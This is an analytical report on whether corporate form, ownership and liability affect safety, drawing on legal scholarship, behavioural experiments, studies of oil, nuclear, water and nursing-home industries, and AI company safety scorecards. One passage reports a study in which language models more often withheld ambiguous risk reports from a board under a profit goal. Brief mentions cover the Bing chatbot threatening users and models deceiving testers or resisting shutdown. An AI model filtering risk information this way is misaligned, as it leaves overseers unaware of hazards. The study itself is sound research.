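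Gadinis (2026) concludes that legal form gives a board more freedom to choose but doesn't guarantee what it will choose. Andrew Goldblatt, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, argues that at OpenAI this freedom has the opposite of its intended effect. Delaware designed the form to protect businesses that put a mission ahead of profit, but OpenAI started with the mission, so the form now protects decisions to put profit first. The 2025 terms limit this freedom only in safety decisions, where they bar OpenAI's board from weighing money. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports an objection from the investors' side by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, that unelected directors can override the people who supplied the money.

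The reporting duty is light. At least once every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of the objectives and standards the board has set for the public benefit, factual information on progress, and the board's own assessment of how well the company has met them. Ebrahim describes the report as annual and public, but Delaware requires annual reporting, publication or outside certification only if the company's own charter or bylaws do.

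Only shareholders who own enough stock can sue to enforce the balance. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a $30 billion stake, which only the largest investors or a big coalition could muster. At OpenAI's November valuation, it is $25 billion. Once a company lists on a national exchange, the threshold becomes 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is smaller. For the $1.5 trillion company, listing therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of 15,000, to about 0.00013% of the shares. At Anthropic's share price on 3 December, $2 million was roughly 16,500 shares.

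A wealthy donor or a small pension fund could now take Anthropic's board to court. But anyone suing on the company's behalf must normally have owned shares at the time of the decision, so a campaign group that bought shares after a reckless release usually could not challenge it. The lower threshold also helps investors who think the board gives profit too little weight, since the board must consider their financial interests too. Weiss reports that nobody is known to have sued in Delaware to enforce a company's public benefit. The listed companies with this status, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic, so there is little relevant experience to draw on.

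The public can't bring such a case. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to someone merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a model can still sue for the injury, as they could sue any company, but can't ask a court to make the board weigh public safety properly. This limit has a practical reason, since almost everybody has some interest in "the long-term benefit of humanity", and if they could all sue, the company could face a lawsuit over every decision. But it leaves enforcement to the people who gain most when the board favours profit.

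### Pressures that need no legal duty

A board that is legally free to wait may still feel financial pressure not to. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit structure without caps on investors' profits. No statute required the conversion, but OpenAI needed the money and the investors could set the terms.

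The threat of a takeover can put pressure on a company before anyone makes a bid. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this process "amoral drift". A bidder might offer shareholders $10 more per share than the market price and plan to raise profits by dropping the company's safety work. Someone with 1,000 shares would gain $10,000 by selling, and their decision would almost certainly not settle the outcome. They may sell even if they would rather the company stayed careful, and so may everyone else. Managers who want to keep their jobs expect this and drop the safety work themselves. Hart and Zingales add that many directors believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without a bidder.

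*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic when both were still private and had few outside shareholders who could pressure them. It argues that their founders guarded against the wrong people, because weakening investors left power with "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who hold large stakes and whom the company cannot do without. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

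Paying staff in shares changes which risks they want to take. Suppose an early release has a 90% chance of raising the share price by 30% and a 10% chance of destroying the company. On average, the release raises the value of the shares by 17%, so an engineer whose wealth is mostly in stock may favour it. An engineer on salary alone gains nothing if the price rises and has a 10% chance of losing their job. AI engineers can easily find new jobs, which removes that reason for caution.

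The chapter's main evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman. A sale of employees' shares was in doubt at the time, but it went ahead early in 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. The timing fits the theory, but the chapter presents its account of what happened only as speculation. Employees might have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had behaved badly.

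Its proposed remedies also have weaknesses. A company could give staff more shares if it meets safety targets, but such awards usually pay out after three years, and a hazard might take much longer to appear. It could instead borrow at low interest through bonds that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's stake. But few investors would accept a low return to support a mission, at least on the scale AI companies need.

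Weiss agrees that whoever supplies the money, computing power or expertise can influence a board whatever its formal powers, but he doubts that special legal forms help. An ordinary Delaware company can already give an outsider a contractual veto over specified decisions. Investors rarely sue start-ups because venture capitalists depend on their reputation with founders. Such a reputation matters less to shareholders of a listed company, who may never deal with its founders.

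Weiss also shows how a cap on profits can give an owner a financial reason to vote against a safety feature. Suppose a company worth $100 million has two equal owners, and the feature is equally likely to raise its value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. The feature adds $5 million on average, so an owner without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports it. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million would get $50 million in the good case and $45 million in the bad one, an average loss of $2.5 million.

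His last objection is that investors may pay less for shares in a company whose trustees can overrule them, and founders may hesitate to build a company they could lose control of. Weiss thinks this would badly hurt an average start-up, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were attractive enough to dictate unusual terms. The objection is therefore weakest for the few companies that build the most capable systems.

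Hwang and Lund are more hopeful in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025). They note that nonprofit foundations or trusts control Carlsberg, Rolex, IKEA and the chocolate maker Hershey, all successful companies. In Denmark, about 1,400 such foundations account for 5–10% of economic activity. Hansmann's theory depends on buyers being unable to judge quality, so it does not explain why a foundation would own a brewery. Hwang and Lund suggest that a clear purpose can serve much of the function that shareholders serve elsewhere, because it gives managers a goal and gives employees a reason to work hard and to object when the company strays.

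If Hwang and Lund are right, drift is not inevitable. But their examples mainly show that such companies can survive and make money, not that they take more care to avoid harming strangers, which is rarely a major issue in brewing. An established brewer can also fund much of its growth from its own sales, while the AI companies have had to keep raising money from investors. Investors can punish a company for falling behind without going to court. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value because investors feared it was losing the AI race.

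### Experiments on money, markets and shared decisions

The best-known experiment on whether trading weakens moral restraint is Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013). German students could either save a healthy mouse or take €10 and let the experimenters kill it. Of the students who decided alone, 46% took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, knowing that the mouse would be killed if they made a deal, and 72% of the sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. In a market with several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76%.

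The market may not have caused this large difference. The traders had ten rounds to make a deal, while those who decided alone chose once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) reproduced the gap and attributed it to the repetition. That might be the more relevant finding for a company board, which decides on one release after another. But students in a laboratory have no colleagues to face afterwards and no legal duties. They also know for certain that the mouse will die, whereas a board usually faces a small chance of a very large harm, which is easier to explain away.

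For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to propose experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally, picked 45 of the 95 proposals at random, and ran them online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour worse by about a tenth of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The results differed between designs by more than chance would explain, so a striking result from one experiment may be a poor guide to what another would find.

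These small stakes make it hard to draw conclusions about AI companies. A billion dollars might affect people more than a few euros do, but directors, unlike online participants, can lose their reputations. The study is evidence against the idea that competition reliably makes decent people careless. It is weaker evidence against the race models, in which ordinary people cut corners because they would otherwise lose.

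Boards decide as groups, which raises a different problem. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber put people in groups of eight and had them choose at the same time between taking money and sparing the group's eight mice. If even one person took the money, all eight mice died. Significantly more people took it than when each decided alone about one mouse, mainly because they thought somebody else would take it anyway.

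The voting rule matters a great deal. If 46% of people would take the money, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.54 to the eighth power, or less than 1%. If one refusal were enough to save the mice, the chance that all eight would take the money is about 0.2%. People would probably choose differently under the second rule, but the calculation shows why it helps to give several people the power to stop a release. Most boards decide by majority, which falls between these two rules, and directors can talk to each other before they vote. But a director who expects to be outvoted still has much the same excuse as the students, that one person's choice won't change the outcome.

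A board also depends on the information passed up to it. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether a profit goal changes what AI models pass on. Eight language models played a financial assistant at an invented maker of cleaning products and read reports with ambiguous warning signs. In one report, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the threshold for telling the board. Each model read the reports with and without an instruction to maximise profitability. The instruction also reminded the models not to escalate routine matters or miss serious ones. Over 3,600 trials, the models recommended 74.4% of reports for the board's attention without the instruction and 60.5% with it. The share was 66% when the instruction also spelled out the consequences of both kinds of mistake.

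The models nearly always acknowledged the risk in their reasoning, but with a profit goal they more often found financial reasons to dismiss it. This counts as a failure in So's study, although the reports were deliberately ambiguous and a sensible reviewer could have reached either conclusion. When a danger was obvious, every model escalated it regardless of its instructions. Three of the eight models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, hardly changed their judgments of the risk. All eight were small or dated by late 2026. In a preliminary test, the effect on OpenAI's o4-mini fell from about 20 percentage points to 3 when the model reasoned for longer.

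The experiment matters to a board whose company uses AI to sort incident reports, because the directors would not know which risks the AI had dismissed. It is not direct evidence of how human directors behave, and it is less clearly about profit than the paper's title suggests. In a follow-up with four models and 3,240 trials, So compared different goals and measured how much more often the models dismissed a risk. Telling them to maximise profit raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points, but maximising growth or efficiency raised it by 9.7, and a goal worded as "stakeholder aligned" by 6.4, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Only a goal that mentioned safety alone left the rate roughly unchanged. Adding safety to the profit goal also raised it by 6.4 points, so a company that told its models to balance profit against the public good might see little improvement.

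## Safety records in other hazardous industries

Researchers can compare different kinds of owner in oil drilling, power generation, water supply and nursing care because each industry has a large enough record of harm and rule-breaking. Unlike the experiments, these records show how companies behaved when real costs and real people were involved. But nobody assigned the owners at random, so the strength of each comparison depends on how well it rules out other explanations.

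### Small oil producers in Texas

Texas provides an unusually clear test of the judgment-proof problem, the prediction that firms with little to lose will take too little care. When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator must plug it to keep oil and salty water from leaking into the groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the state becomes responsible for the "orphan well". In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring operators to post a bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay if the operator doesn't. The rule applied to each firm when it renewed its annual licence, from March 2002 onwards. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that insurers based their prices on a firm's finances and safety record, so a firm that had counted on bankruptcy now had to pay for its risks in advance.

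Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to see what the operators did next. Most of them were tiny. The smallest fifth earned less than $27,000 a year, and the largest fifth began at about $1 million. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of established firms that left the industry each year, counting from March to February:

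| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bond takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The firms that could not afford the bond had been relying most on bankruptcy. Before the change, departing firms in the smaller four-fifths orphaned about 0.09 wells per lease they had operated, roughly five times the rate among the largest fifth. Afterwards, the smaller firms' rate fell by two-thirds. Across the state, newly orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Small firms also broke the water-protection rules about a third less often per lease, while large firms' behaviour hardly changed.

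Some of this improvement came from a change in which firms were drilling. In the year of the bond, firms in the smallest 60% transferred 12.8% of their best leases to other operators, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Boomhower found that most of the small firms' lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records. This shift, which the theory predicted, supports the size claim.

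Something else might have changed in Texas at the same time, so Boomhower checked the state's other rule changes, which were mostly procedural, and compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by about two-thirds in Texas, or by about half after he allowed for Louisiana's trend. But he could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so the decline doesn't show that small firms in particular became safer.

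The Texas study supports the claim about size less than it first appears to, because every AI company would count as large by its standard. A start-up with $2 million in sales would be in the largest fifth. The study compares firms that could pay for their wells with firms that could not, and plugging a well is cheap. According to the energy research group IEEFA, Texas spent $575 million plugging 47,757 orphaned wells between 1984 and March 2026, which works out at about $12,000 each. Even Alphabet could not pay for the worst accidents that people fear from AI, so by this test it would count as a small firm.

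The bond did not end the problem either. IEEFA estimates that the state's bill for plugging orphan wells has grown by an average of 22% a year since 2016, because there are more of them, they are deeper and plugging costs more. Operators can still structure their businesses to avoid paying. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, a company that arrived in the New Mexico oil fields in 2015, filed for bankruptcy protection within four years and left 401 wells. Its leaders also moved assets and debts between companies they managed. A bond has to keep up with the cost of the harm, and someone has to check that it does.

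### Listed companies and pressure from investors

Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift implies that listed companies should do more harm than private ones, because each of their many shareholders feels little responsibility. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, tested this by matching 2,345 American companies to federal environmental records for 2007 to 2016. They focused on greenhouse gases because the harm is spread across everyone, so the polluter bears very little of it.

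Shive and Forster found that independent private companies emitted 33% less than listed ones, after allowing for industry, state, size and debt. In a separate programme that covers the heaviest emitters, the gap was 72%. The environmental regulator also took fewer actions against the private companies, though comparing each one only with its closest listed match removed most of that difference. Private companies owned by private-equity funds, which buy businesses to sell later at a profit, polluted about as much as listed ones. The cause may therefore be impatient investors, whether or not the company is listed. OpenAI's outside investors also expect a return, so this evidence gives little reason to think that its delayed listing makes it safer.

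There are several reasons to be cautious about the headline number. Independent private companies made up only about 5% of the sample, and in the energy industry, which produces most of the emissions, the most common kind was a customer-owned cooperative. We may not learn much about a founder-owned technology company by comparing a farmers' electricity cooperative with a listed power company. The result also depends on the statistical adjustments, since in the raw figures the private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue. For electricity companies, Shive and Forster could adjust for the power each one generated, which is a better measure than revenue. The gap was then only about a fifth, and it halved when they allowed for the age of the generators.

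Shive and Forster's results on listed companies bear on whether having more people oversee a company makes it more careful. Each extra director was associated with about 7% lower emissions. Shive and Forster had expected the reverse because they thought people in a smaller group would feel more responsible, which is much the same reasoning as in the mouse experiment with groups of eight. They suspect that a larger board is more likely to have a member or committee in charge of environmental matters. If so, it helps to give someone on the board a specific job, and adding directors without one would do little. Companies also emitted about 10% less for every 10 percentage points of their stock that mutual funds held, but funds may prefer to buy cleaner companies. The same question arises for investors who campaign on green issues.

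Publicity had less effect on emissions. Private companies that had to publish annual financial reports emitted more than twice as much as those that did not, probably because most of the reporting companies were big energy producers. Still, there is no sign that the reports restrained pollution. Older companies, which presumably had more of a reputation to protect, were no cleaner than young ones.

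Shive and Forster found only mixed evidence that short-term pressure was to blame. Companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to profit surprises emitted more, but the link disappeared once the analysis included other features of ownership and governance. The evidence on workplace injuries is more direct. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), compared injury records at American workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts for the companies that owned them. Injury rates were higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably. Managers who are about to fall short can close the gap by raising workloads and cutting spending, and both were associated with the extra injuries.

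The link between meeting profit targets and higher injury rates does not prove that managers traded safety for profit, because a factory working at full capacity to fill orders might both meet its target and injure more people. But Caskey and Ozel also found that the link was weaker where unions were strong and where injury claims did more to raise the employer's insurance premiums, which busy factories alone would not easily explain. For AI companies, an equivalent of the quarterly profit forecast is the launch date they have promised to investors and customers.

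### Government owners

*When Governments Regulate Governments*, by Konisky and Teodoro, found that public bodies had worse compliance records than private owners of the same kinds of facilities. It compared public and private owners of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the US Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011, and of 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013. These are good cases because the two kinds of owner do nearly identical work under the same rules. The finding is evidence against the view that profit is the main cause of carelessness.

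Relative to the average, public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely to break air pollution rules in a given year and about 20% more likely to be serious violators. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations, such as exceeding the limit for a contaminant, and 29% more failures to test the water or report the results. The absolute differences are small. The average utility had 0.15 health violations a year, so 14% more means one extra violation per utility about every fifty years. The larger gap in testing and reporting is better evidence of how utilities are run, because a utility controls whether it tests its water but may not control how polluted its source is.

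Konisky and Teodoro attribute the difference to politics. The manager of a private utility can ask its price regulator for permission to charge customers for a new filter, but a public manager has to persuade elected officials to raise water bills or taxes. Public bodies also risk less by breaking the rules. A regulator can drive a company out of business, but it could not realistically close the US Navy. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered species, Congress gave it an exemption.

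The enforcement records partly support this. Public plants and hospitals that broke the air rules were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones. Regulators also seemed slightly less likely to take other action against them, or to take formal action against public water utilities, but these differences could be due to chance. Earnhart (2004), a study of municipal wastewater plants in Kansas, also noted that enforcement agencies seldom act against public polluters.

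These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of ownership from the effects of other differences between the facilities. Public hospitals often serve poorer areas and have less money, and Konisky and Teodoro could adjust for this only with county-level data. When they widened the air analysis to large facilities of every type, the public ones still looked worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

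Public bodies might break rules more often than private owners and still improve just as much after an inspection, so a worse record doesn't mean that enforcement is wasted on them. The Institute for Policy & Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* examines this question for private and government-owned facilities under the Clean Water Act. A regulator deciding where to send its inspectors needs to know how much each kind of owner will change, and it can't learn that from violation counts alone.

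The same data provide a little mixed evidence about size. A water utility serving twice as many people had about 18% fewer health violations, which fits the idea that large organisations can spread the cost of expertise. But plants and hospitals that emitted enough to count as major sources of air pollution were much more likely to break the rules than smaller ones, probably because they had more equipment that could fail and more rules to follow.

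### Reactors and nursing homes under new owners

When a facility is sold, researchers can compare it before and after the change of owner, which removes many of the differences between sites. Around 2000, American states began to deregulate electricity, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Many people feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that regulated utilities kept, and found that safety had improved at the reactors that were sold. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, while they generated more electricity.

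The explanation is what an accident costs the owner. A reactor's fuel is cheap, and most of its other costs, such as staff, stay the same whether it runs or not, so nearly all the revenue from an extra day of running is profit. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1.4 million in sales each day it is shut down. A regulated utility lost less from a shutdown because it could usually recover its costs from its customers. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners improved maintenance and management for this reason. She also warns that the mechanism depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep a faulty reactor running to avoid losing sales.

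Other economists have questioned the size of the improvement. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in the same journal in *Comment*. Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign that the sales made reactors less safe, which was the original fear. The result may not hold in other countries, though. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied reactors' reliability, which is related to safety but not the same, and found that the effects of restructuring varied widely between countries and were clearest in the United States and Canada.

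Most of the utilities that sold reactors were already companies with shareholders, so the sales were also not a test of private against public ownership. They changed how much money the owner lost when something went wrong.

Nursing homes show what can happen when financial incentives work against safety. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues, in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), studied American homes bought by private-equity funds, using the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. These homes took in healthier patients, which would have biased a simple comparison in their favour. Because people tend to choose a home nearby, the researchers instead compared patients who lived closer to a private-equity home with similar patients who lived further away. They estimated that private-equity ownership raised mortality by 11%, or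 about 11 extra deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred. The homes also cut nursing staff and complied less well with standards of care.

That estimate depends on the assumption that distance affects patients' health only through the choice of home. It also mostly compares one kind of private owner with another, since most American nursing homes were already run for profit. The contrast with the reactors is still instructive, because a home that employs fewer nurses saves money immediately, and a grieving family can seldom tell whether another nurse would have made a difference. This is close to the case Hart, Shleifer and Vishny described, in which an owner keeps the savings from a loss of quality that no contract covers.

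Private equity does not always have this effect. Shive and Forster cite studies which found that restaurants did better on health inspections and workplaces became safer after private-equity takeovers. In both cases, someone outside the business records the harm and makes the owner pay for it. A restaurant inspector can see a dirty kitchen, and injured workers can claim compensation.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

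Ownership explains less of the difference in safety across these industries than the profit claim would suggest. Profit-seeking owners seem to have run reactors at least as safely as their predecessors and nursing homes less safely. Public owners, which have no shareholders, broke environmental rules more often than companies did. Small drillers in Texas had the same profit motive before and after the bond, but they behaved differently afterwards because they could no longer leave the clean-up bill to the state. UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation* quotes Boomhower as concluding that rules which make firms accountable for clean-up costs are "an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries".

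These studies can be read as showing that liability and outside enforcement matter more than who owns the business, although none compared ownership with enforcement directly and only Boomhower's examined a change in liability. Some of the evidence also suggests that ownership matters even when companies are subject to the same rules. In Shive and Forster's data, the gap between listed and independent private companies was larger for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which federal programmes already controlled, than for carbon dioxide. Owners still differ in how they use the freedom that rules leave them, and AI developers have a great deal of freedom.

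The pattern is also a problem for the independence claim. If public bodies escape punishment because another part of government hesitates to punish them, a government that built its own AI would oversee its own laboratory poorly. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, whom Konisky and Teodoro quote, made the general point in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

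### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Each of these studies counts frequent events. Texas inspectors record violations every month, and enough nursing-home patients die to reveal an 11% difference. Some harms from AI are also frequent, including leaked personal data and bad medical advice from chatbots. The lesson from Texas probably applies well to these harms, since regulators can count the incidents and a company can afford to pay for them.

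Even in the nuclear industry, catastrophes are too rare to show whether a change of ownership makes them more likely. With 388 reactors running, there is a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as the one at Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, according to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015). At that rate, 50 reactors would average between 0.006 and 0.015 such accidents in ten years. Even if selling them to new owners doubled the risk, a study that followed all 50 for a decade would have at least a 97% chance of seeing no such accident. Hausman therefore had to use fires and unplanned power changes instead, presuming that a plant with fewer of them is also less likely to melt down.

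Preventing common faults may not reduce the risk of a catastrophe. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* reports that nuclear accidents have become less frequent but more severe. A plant owner who loses money with every shutdown has good reason to prevent the common faults that cause shutdowns, but much less reason to build a higher sea wall against a wave that might never come. Similarly, an AI model that gives fewer offensive answers than its predecessor may be no less likely to help someone make a weapon or to resist being switched off.

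The size of the harm matters too. An insurer can put a price on plugging a well, but the Fukushima accident had caused $166 billion in damage by 2015, and Hausman points out that limited liability already leaves reactor owners with too little reason to prevent a disaster on that scale. Strict regulation has to make up the difference, and it can because engineers largely agree on what makes a reactor safe and inspectors can shut one down. Water regulators likewise know what level of arsenic is unsafe. Nobody has an equivalent limit for an AI model's ability to deceive its testers, and a new model can make last year's tests obsolete, whereas reactors and water mains stay in service for decades.

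One of Hausman's smaller caveats may apply to AI better than her main result does. She warns that an owner whose plant is about to close might skip repairs, because there are no future profits to protect. An AI company that was running out of money, or that expected a rival to overtake it for good, would also lose this reason to be careful, even if its market value had been enormous a month earlier.

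## How large and small AI companies compare

Google held back its chatbot until a competitor released one. It had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but let only a limited number of outsiders try it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting that December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a startup if its chatbot gave wrong answers, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup".

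Google's caution faded within weeks. By January, according to The New York Times, the company was planning to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to speed up its internal reviews. It announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public six weeks after announcing it, labelling it an experiment. Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought it wasn't ready.

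The fall in the share price suggests that Dean was right about the risk to Google's reputation. But once ChatGPT had succeeded, Google also looked bad for having no chatbot to offer, so concern for its reputation became a reason to hurry. Safety may not have been the only reason for the earlier delay, since a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on Google's search advertisements. Dean was also worried about wrong answers, which are frequent and visible, and concern for reputation is best at preventing failures of that kind.

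Not all diversified firms were cautious, and much of the pressure on Google came from another large company. Microsoft had as much to lose as Google, yet it put a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard. Within days the chatbot was insulting and threatening some users, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations.

### Safety scores by type of company

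The newest broad comparison of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six domains.

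At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are rules on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

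| Company | Type | Safety Index (maximum 4.3) | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI-only | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | AI-only | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Z.ai (China) | AI-only | 0.88 (D-) | None published |
| DeepSeek (China) | AI-only | 0.47 (F) | None published |
| Mistral (France) | AI-only | 0.33 (F) | None published |
| Magic (US) | AI-only | Not graded | 11% |
| Cohere (Canada) | AI-only | Not graded | 8% |
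| Google DeepMind | Diversified | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | Diversified | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| Alibaba (China) | Diversified | 0.87 (D-) | None published |
| Microsoft | Diversified | Not graded | 18% |
| Amazon | Diversified | Not graded | 18% |
| Nvidia | Diversified | Not graded | 16% |
| Naver (South Korea) | Diversified | Not graded | 10% |
| xAI | AI-only until SpaceX bought it in 2026 | 0.65 (F) | 16% |
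| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Technology group, hard to classify | Not graded | 24% |

AI-only and diversified firms have similar average scores. Excluding xAI, the AI-only firms average 1.32 on the Safety Index and the diversified firms average 1.40. SaferAI scored the firms' frameworks before SpaceX bought xAI. On those scores, the AI-only firms have a higher mean (20% against 17%) but a lower median (16% against 18%).

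The AI-only firms vary more than the diversified firms. They take the top two and bottom two places on the Safety Index, and the top two and last place for frameworks, while the diversified firms are mostly in between. Perhaps a big company has enough lawyers and compliance staff to avoid the worst scores, but no founders who set out to lead on safety. With so few companies, the difference could also be due to chance. Without Anthropic, the AI-only average on the Safety Index would fall from 1.32 to 0.99.

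Among the AI-only firms, market value looks like a better predictor of safety scores. Anthropic and OpenAI are worth far more than the others and score far higher, which fits the argument that a company with more sales can spread the cost of safety work over them. But Microsoft is worth more than either, and its framework scored about half as much. Nationality also complicates the comparison, because every company outside the United States on the Safety Index got a D- or an F. Among the American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47, while Google DeepMind and Meta average 1.67.

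Stelling and colleagues found the diversified firms weak on governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks those decisions. Large companies usually have risk officers and internal auditors for other parts of their business, but Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance and Meta 15%, compared with 49% for Anthropic. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. The companies may have governance arrangements that they haven't described, but outsiders can't rely on those.

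### What the scores measure

Both scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one, and has to assume that official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues graded only the wording of the frameworks, so a company could set its danger threshold far too high and still get credit for having one.

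Meta has a higher overall score in the Safety Index than Alibaba or Z.ai, but a lower grade for current harms. The experts gave Meta a D- for current harms and gave Alibaba and Z.ai a C- each. That domain draws on benchmark results and recorded incidents as well as policies.

The weights and the choice of indicators are also open to dispute. The Safety Index's experts could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked, but the institute weighted all six domains equally. One indicator rewards a legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit, which gives Anthropic and OpenAI an advantage over ordinary companies regardless of their conduct. Another is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful company might lose credit for disagreeing with that policy.

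SaferAI's researchers chose their own weights, and they disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. They put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also considered research and other evidence of what companies do. The two scorecards in the table aren't fully independent, since the Safety Index borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its domain on frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence.

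*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and their use. The average was 40 out of 100, well below the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

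How much a company discloses seems to depend on the kind of customer it has. The four companies that sell only to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosing what goes into their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This may be because business customers can question a supplier before signing a contract, which people who download an app usually can't do.

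Diversified firms may also cooperate more, though the evidence is weak. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the companies that submitted their own transparency reports. Four of the five diversified firms did (all but Alibaba), compared with three of the eight AI-only firms. Anthropic did not. If the type of company made no difference, a gap at least this large in the diversified firms' favour would occur about 18% of the time. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, attributes the differences mainly to each company's own priorities rather than to industry-wide incentives.

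### Which promises companies kept

The best evidence in favour of large companies comes from the promise to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues name six organisations that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. None of them is a diversified firm, while six of the twelve that did publish are. Large companies may find it harder to ignore a public promise because many reporters and regulators are watching them. But this promise was easy to keep, and Naver kept it with a framework that scored 10%.

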